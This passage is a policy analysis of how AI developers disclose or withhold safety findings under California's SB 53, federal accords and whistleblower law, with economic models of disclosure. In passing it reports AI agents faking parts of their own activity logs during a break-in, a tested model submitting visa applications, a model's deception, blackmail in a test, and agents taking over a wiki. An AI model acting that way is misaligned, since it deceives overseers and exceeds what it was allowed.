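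California's officials agreed that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Sixteen days later, METR and Redwood Research published their finding that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This is much better evidence of deception than officials had in early August, but it does not settle whether the incident showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

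Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that officials often need the details of an incident to tell whether it qualifies, but they would get those details from a report. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped either, since it applies only to incidents that meet the same definition. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to give the state little more than a date, a reason and "a short and plain statement", all of it confidential. The company's voluntary report in August was far more informative.

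State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 after members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Wiener was defending his own work and running for Congress when he said this. But SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, and an auditor might have asked about the agents' strange messages in May.

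Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The request required little of the company, and stronger rules would bind its competitors too. Still, a company planning to hide more incidents would be unlikely to ask for a stronger disclosure law.

### Evidence of compliance

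Nobody outside the companies and the state government can say with confidence how well developers are complying with SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The large developers publish frameworks and system cards, but most did so before the law required it. The first annual incident report is not due until January 2027.

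The best-known accusation came from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, in February 2026. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). These safeguards are intended to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

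If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI broke the law by failing to keep its own promise. If OpenAI was right, a developer can write its framework loosely and decide afterwards what it promised. That would be worse for the law than one company's violation, because every developer could do it.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face attack. He is not publicly known to have penalized anyone under SB 53. But one year is a short time for a new law, and the absence of a case is weak evidence that developers have obeyed it.

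### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

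The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. No date applies to the auditors' work itself.

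Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have safety teams, so the auditors are the part of the accord most likely to change anything. Their usefulness will depend on what the companies let them see. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research unusual access to its records of the Hugging Face attack, but only for activity during the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed its security failures. An auditor paid by a company could easily accept similar limits.

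In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still a good one, because the tobacco companies promised independent research in 1954 and then put their lawyers in charge of choosing it.

In October the administration's AI task force also told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. The State Department had said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". But it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, two days after Gold's article, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, one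 of its leaders, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early.

For now the demand seems to depend on political pressure, which can work well on companies that want government contracts and friendly treatment. It also lets the government press one company and ignore another.

### Which employees the law protects

A disclosure law is hard to enforce unless someone inside the company will tell officials when the company breaks it. Merrell Williams, the law firm worker who copied Brown & Williamson's papers, had no special protection for doing so.

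SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This employee may report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter.

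These protections are strong for the people who qualify. An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action even without the report.

But few people qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety teams can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a broken rule, but SB 53 does not protect that engineer for reporting something dangerous but legal. SB 53 does not cover contractors either, so it would not protect a modern Merrell Williams.

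SB 53 also does not protect employees who tell journalists or outside researchers. Three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 had been in contact with outside safety groups, and the law would not have protected such contacts even if they concerned a possible catastrophe. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further and sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

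The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with members of both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who tell their employer, federal officials or Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. "Public health" could include harm to a chatbot's users. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

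### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Two years before the 2026 resignations, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported for Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. They could not mention that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

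Daniel Kokotajlo, the safety researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised and said that he had not known about the threat to employees' equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to carry out the threat. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

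The agreements were a means of suppression even if OpenAI never enforced them, because a former employee who feared losing a fortune would keep quiet about hidden findings as well as ordinary workplace complaints. They also fit badly with the company's public warnings about AI, since executives could describe the danger in general terms while former staff could not describe the company's own conduct. But OpenAI dropped the agreements within days of the press report, without a lawsuit.

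In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after every other route had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline.

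SB 53 grants some of these requests to some staff, but it gives nobody a right to warn the public.

### What departing staff have said

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. That month, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that he had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Senior safety researchers at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, said publicly that they largely agreed with him about the long-term danger.

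David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Robinson's remark could have put his equity at risk under an agreement like those of early 2024. Two people in sensitive jobs were able to speak this bluntly, which is evidence that AI developers have less control over their former staff than OpenAI once tried to have. Their colleagues' willingness to agree in public is even less like what happened in the tobacco industry.

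Both men offered judgements, but neither is known to have revealed a particular finding that his employer had withheld. Someone who leaves a company can usually call its culture broken without breaching a duty of confidentiality, but describing an unpublished test result is much riskier. Robinson would have been well placed to know if a system card had left out a bad result. A court might have to decide whether a person who writes system cards is "responsible for assessing" risk and therefore protected by SB 53. The act also doesn't specify whether it protects people who have already left.

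### Four findings under SB 53

How much SB 53 requires a developer to disclose depends heavily on what its researchers find. Suppose they discover that a new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of the assessment and its result, though it can leave out details that would help an attacker. If it keeps the model for internal use, it doesn't have to publish anything, but it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from that use. In either case, the company may not publicly claim that the model is safe, and a member of the safety team could report it for doing so. Comparable rules would have made it illegal for a cigarette maker to deny what its scientists had found.

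If the researchers found that heavy use of a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, and that some of them harm themselves, SB 53 would not apply, even if hundreds died. The deaths would not come from a single incident, and emotional dependence isn't one of the three kinds of danger in the definition. A similar definition for cigarettes would have excluded lung cancer, because smokers' deaths from it occur separately over many years.

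The ban on false statements would not apply to this second finding either, so Florida has to rely on ordinary consumer law against OpenAI. Starting in July 2027, another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services. That number would be useful, but it would not show whether the chatbot does harm.

A forecast that a model will eliminate two million jobs is even further from what SB 53 covers. Unemployment is neither an injury nor damage to property, and the act explicitly excludes falls in share value. The developer could keep the forecast secret, publish only the favorable parts or publicly deny that it expected any job losses. The act would not protect an economist who objected. If the company was selling shares, securities law might restrict what it told investors, but that law protects investors, not the people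 losing their jobs.

The fourth case is a study that nobody starts. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the assessments they make under their frameworks, but it sets no minimum list of tests. The state can seek a penalty if a company skips a test for biological weapons that its framework promised, but there is no violation if the framework never mentioned the test. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty can encourage companies to do fewer or less rigorous assessments, because each assessment creates something to report.

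The EU's rules make it harder for developers to avoid studying their models' risks, because developers must evaluate models with systemic risk. They must also record how much energy a model consumes, which would cover a small part of the environmental research that OpenAI reportedly set aside. But regulators see that figure only if they ask for it, and developers do not have to publish it.

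## Why a company publishes, withholds or never does the study

The law lets AI developers decide what to do with many of their findings, and even one company does not always decide the same way. OpenAI published research on dependent users, reportedly set aside research on AI's environmental effects, and said nothing publicly about agents taking over a German wiki until Reuters reported it.

### Ten cases compared

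| Case | Harm | Effect of the finding on sales | Could outsiders find it? | Did liability follow? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers: nicotine and cancer | Present | Hurt | Cancer yes, the companies' nicotine research no | Yes, decades later | Hid the nicotine research, disputed the link to cancer |
| Exxon: global warming | Forecast | Threatened them through regulation | Yes | More than 20 suits by 2023 | Published in journals, cast doubt in advertisements |
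| Meta: Project Mercury | Present | Hurt | Partly, through similar studies | Yes, in wider cases about young users | Ended the study, published nothing, called it flawed |
| Anthropic: Claude's blackmail in a test | Forecast | Little, once fixed | Yes, by testing the model | None known | Published |
| OpenAI: deception by GPT-6.1 Astra | Mostly forecast | Cost it a launch | No, the model was unreleased | None known | Shelved the model, confirmed why after a press report |
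| OpenAI: economic and environmental effects | Both | No help, possible harm | Partly | None known | Reportedly set research aside |
| OpenAI and MIT: dependence on ChatGPT | Present | Could hurt | Partly | Suits over harm to users | Published |
| Anthropic: Claude leading users astray | Present | Could hurt | Individual cases, not the rate | None known | Published |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | Present | Could hurt | Yes, the victim had logs | Investigations and state suits | Disclosed its role within about a day of learning of it |
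| OpenAI: the German wiki | Present | Could hurt | Yes, but few people were looking | None known | Confirmed it after a press report |

Knowing whether a harm was present or forecast does little to predict whether a company published its findings. Exxon cast doubt on a forecast, while Anthropic published findings about harm to its current users. A finding's effect on sales is a better predictor, because none of these companies is known to have hidden a finding that helped its product. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published research that could have put customers off.

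The chance of exposure seems to matter too, since OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in differently from the German wiki. Liability usually came years after the decision, if at all, so managers had to guess how large it would be.

Ten cases are too few for statistics, and they are not a fair sample because they exclude any finding that a company has successfully hidden.

### When withholding pays

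Suppose a company already has an unwelcome finding and cares only about money. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- **B** is what it gains by publishing, such as a better reputation.
- **S** is the sales it loses when the public learns of the finding.
- **E** is the added liability, because the finding helps people who sue.
- **C** is the extra penalty for concealment, including fines and lost trust.
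- **p** is the chance that a hidden finding comes out anyway.

One source of B is the hope of avoiding stricter rules. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) modelled companies facing new disclosure regulation and found that they would volunteer more information, but mostly just enough to prevent the regulation. As evidence that companies worry about E, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how, in cyber insurance, companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It expects the same with AI.

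If the company publishes, it ends up with B − S − E. If it withholds, it loses nothing unless the finding comes out, in which case it loses the sales, pays the liability and pays for the concealment as well. On average, withholding therefore yields −p(S + E + C). Publishing is the better choice when

p > (S + E − B) / (S + E + C).

The numbers below are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars.

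| Finding | B | S | E | C | p | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cigarette is addictive and deadly | 0 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 0.1 | −120 | −18 |
| A model sometimes deceives users, and the developer can fix it | 15 | 5 | 2 | 30 | 0.5 | +8 | −18.5 |
| Heavy use of a chatbot makes lonely people dependent | 3 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0.3 | −52 | −25.5 |

The cigarette maker withholds its study, and would keep doing so until the chance of exposure passed two in three. The developer with the deceptive model publishes, and would do so even if there were no chance of exposure, because the gain of 15 exceeds the combined losses of 7.

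The finding about dependence puts the developer closer to the cigarette maker's position. Publishing earns the developer a little respect, but the remedy may be to get customers to use the product less, and the people harmed can sue. Outsiders can discover part of the problem. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reported on an analysis of conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. But outsiders can't count how often this happens among all users, so the example puts p at 0.3. The developer would publish only if p were above 0.61.

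That seems to conflict with what OpenAI and Anthropic did, since both published research on users who came to depend on a chatbot or followed its bad advice. One explanation is that their findings were fairly mild. OpenAI's study with MIT found modest correlations, and Anthropic's found that severe cases were rare. If B, C and p stay the same, the developer in the example publishes when S and E add up to less than about 17 and withholds when the total is higher, so a company that publishes mild bad news may still hide worse news. The other explanation is that these companies had motives besides money.

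Shapira and Zingales (2026) did a similar calculation with real figures in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*. The chemical company DuPont used the toxic substance PFOA to make Teflon. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had reached the water supplies of nearby communities and met to decide what to do. DuPont doubled production without installing an incinerator, which would have cost about $19 million, counting decades of running costs at their 1984 value.

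DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion in fines and settlements, but most of it decades later. Using 1984 interest rates, Shapira and Zingales value those payments at only about $100 million at the time of the meeting. The incinerator was therefore worth its price only if DuPont thought it had more than a 19 percent chance of getting caught. Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, and the figure leaves out damage to the company's reputation. The executives were deciding whether to cut pollution, not whether to publish, but delay affects both decisions the same way, because a company loses sales as soon as it publishes and may not pay for withholding until 30 years later.

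The people who make these decisions may never face the consequences. By the time news about PFOA spread, the DuPont managers of the 1980s had died, had retired or were never mentioned in the press.

### Why silence doesn't give the company away

The calculation so far assumes that a company loses nothing by staying silent unless somebody exposes the finding. In theory, customers could punish silence even without exposure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but can't lie. If he keeps quiet, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three. For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller does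 best by giving the true number.

Economists call this unravelling. The sellers with the best products disclose their quality, which makes the rest look worse, so the best of those disclose too, and so on down to the worst. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide data but not falsify it. If unravelling happened in AI, a developer that left a deception test out of its system card would lose as much business as one that reported a terrible score.

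Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) drops that assumption. In its model, each company makes a different product and must pay to learn how much harm it does. Customers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never did the research, so companies that hide bad results benefit when others didn't do any.

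Another example with invented numbers shows roughly how much this helps. Suppose that the harm done by products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that half of all companies have studied theirs. Customers who hear nothing will assume a harm of about 59, which is the average for all silent companies, including those that never looked (average 50) and those that found a harm above 59 (average 79). No company with a result above 59 has a reason to reveal it, so about 41 percent of the companies that did the research withhold it. If nine in ten companies had done the research, customers who heard nothing would assume 76, and only 24 percent of the companies that knew would stay silent.

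Real people are less suspicious than this. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which some participants chose whether to disclose information to others. They mostly withheld bad news, and many of the others weren't suspicious enough when told nothing, unless they repeatedly got feedback on how they had done. Someone choosing a chatbot is probably even less likely to wonder which studies its maker hasn't published.

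Wary customers may still get a flattering picture of a product if they can't read everything about it. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. AI developers can do much the same in model cards, the short documents that describe what their models can do. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) warns that sellers can choose favourable benchmarks and say less about safety risks. It notes a similar pattern in voluntary nutrition labels, which makers of healthier food often used and makers of less healthy food often did not.

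Unravelling also requires customers to care about the harm. A business that buys an AI model to replace its clerks will pay just as much if the developer says nothing about job losses. The same is true of electricity use, unless the customer pays for the electricity. So OpenAI faces little market pressure to publish the economic and environmental research it reportedly set aside.

### When a company would rather not know

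A company can also avoid the choice between publishing and withholding by not doing the study. Suppose the developer in the dependence example has no results yet. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a study will find serious dependence and a 0.4 chance of a reassuring result, which would have a payoff of 10. Not studying has a payoff of −20, because critics will complain and a court may decide that the developer should have known.

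At p = 0.3, the developer would withhold a bad result and lose 25.5 on average. Studying therefore yields 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 25.5 = −11.3. That is better than the −20 from not studying, so the developer does the study, publishes a good result and withholds a bad one.

If stronger protection for whistleblowers raises p to 0.7, the developer would lose 59.5 by withholding a bad result and 52 by publishing it, so it would publish. But the expected payoff from studying dependence is then 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 52 = −27.2. That is worse than the −20 from not studying it, so the developer does not do the study.

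In between, the developer stops doing the study once p passes 0.47, but it would not have published a bad result until p passed 0.61. So with these numbers, no chance of exposure is high enough to make it publish one. Higher penalties don't make it publish either. If p stays at 0.3 and a legislature raises C from 30, the developer gives up the study when C reaches about 78, but it would not have published until C reached about 118.

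Other invented numbers would give less gloomy results, but economists have found the same problem in more careful models. Polinsky and Shavell show that companies value research more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can use good results and withhold bad ones. A duty to publish gives customers better information about existing studies but leads to fewer studies. The balance between these effects varies by case, so the duty can leave the public better or worse off.

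Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, add an agency that sometimes catches companies hiding results and fines them. They note that the agency could also stand for lawsuits, whistleblowers or journalists. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces both hiding and testing, and testing falls even when enforcement is too weak to stop the hiding. Enforcement can also make a company's silence look better, because people who trust the agency assume that if it finds nothing, there was nothing to find. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that sellers may disclose less often when damages rise or when they are more likely to get caught.

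These results are about imaginary companies, but DuPont's history is some evidence that real ones behave this way. Shapira and Zingales argue that American chemical law relied on manufacturers to report damaging information about their own products, which gave makers of profitable chemicals a reason to suppress what they knew and avoid paying for more tests.

One remedy is to reduce what a company loses by publishing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants suggested safe harbours, which would protect companies from some liability when they report a risk. Suppose the developer in the example faced no added liability if it published. At p = 0.3, it would then lose 22 by publishing, less than the 25.5 it loses by withholding. Studying would yield −9.2, so it would do the study and publish whatever it found.

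In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report overdue information about risks without facing the full penalties. According to Shapira and Zingales, the companies sent in 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. This suggests that companies had been withholding a lot of information and that leniency can get them to disclose it.

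But E is partly compensation for people the product has hurt, so a complete safe harbour would inform the public at the victims' expense. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the published study as evidence while letting them sue on other grounds.

Under strict liability, by contrast, which the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco want the court to apply, a company has to pay for the harm however careful it was, so it can't save money by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell point out that such a company may want to publish even bad results if customers can use them to protect themselves, because that reduces the harm it has to pay for. But the theory assumes that money fully compensates the victims, which it can't do for a death.

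### What the calculation leaves out

Some managers would publish a dangerous finding at a loss because they think hiding it is wrong. Employees who threaten to resign make withholding more expensive, and those who might talk to a journalist raise p. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines all such reasons for silence or openness into one random cost or benefit that only the company can see. Two companies with the same finding and the same lawyers might then act differently, and an outsider who sees only silence could not tell why a company stayed silent.

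The calculation also assumes that a company that does no study knows nothing, but in practice its staff often have a fair idea of the harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages, who could not keep up with the disturbing content. A company in that position has no measured rate of harm to publish, but would struggle to convince a jury that it had no warning.

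The most important omission for AI developers may be the chance to fix the product. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes information that only predicts what something is worth from information that can make it worth more. A study of dependence could make a chatbot worth more if it showed the developer how to change it. In the example with p at 0.7, the developer would do the study if a bad result led to a fix worth more than 12, and would then publish the result too. The cigarette makers had much less hope of such a fix.

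Finally, a government can require the study. In the same example, a penalty that raised the cost of not studying from 20 to 30 would make the developer do the research and publish it. At p = 0.3, however, the developer would do the research and hide a bad result, so a duty to test also needs a real chance that hidden results will be exposed.

The government also has to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American rules that make bicycle makers test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists an open flame, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. Regulators who wanted a test for dependence on chatbots would have to decide how many hours of use to study, over how many months and in which users, and most of the data needed for those choices belongs to the developers.
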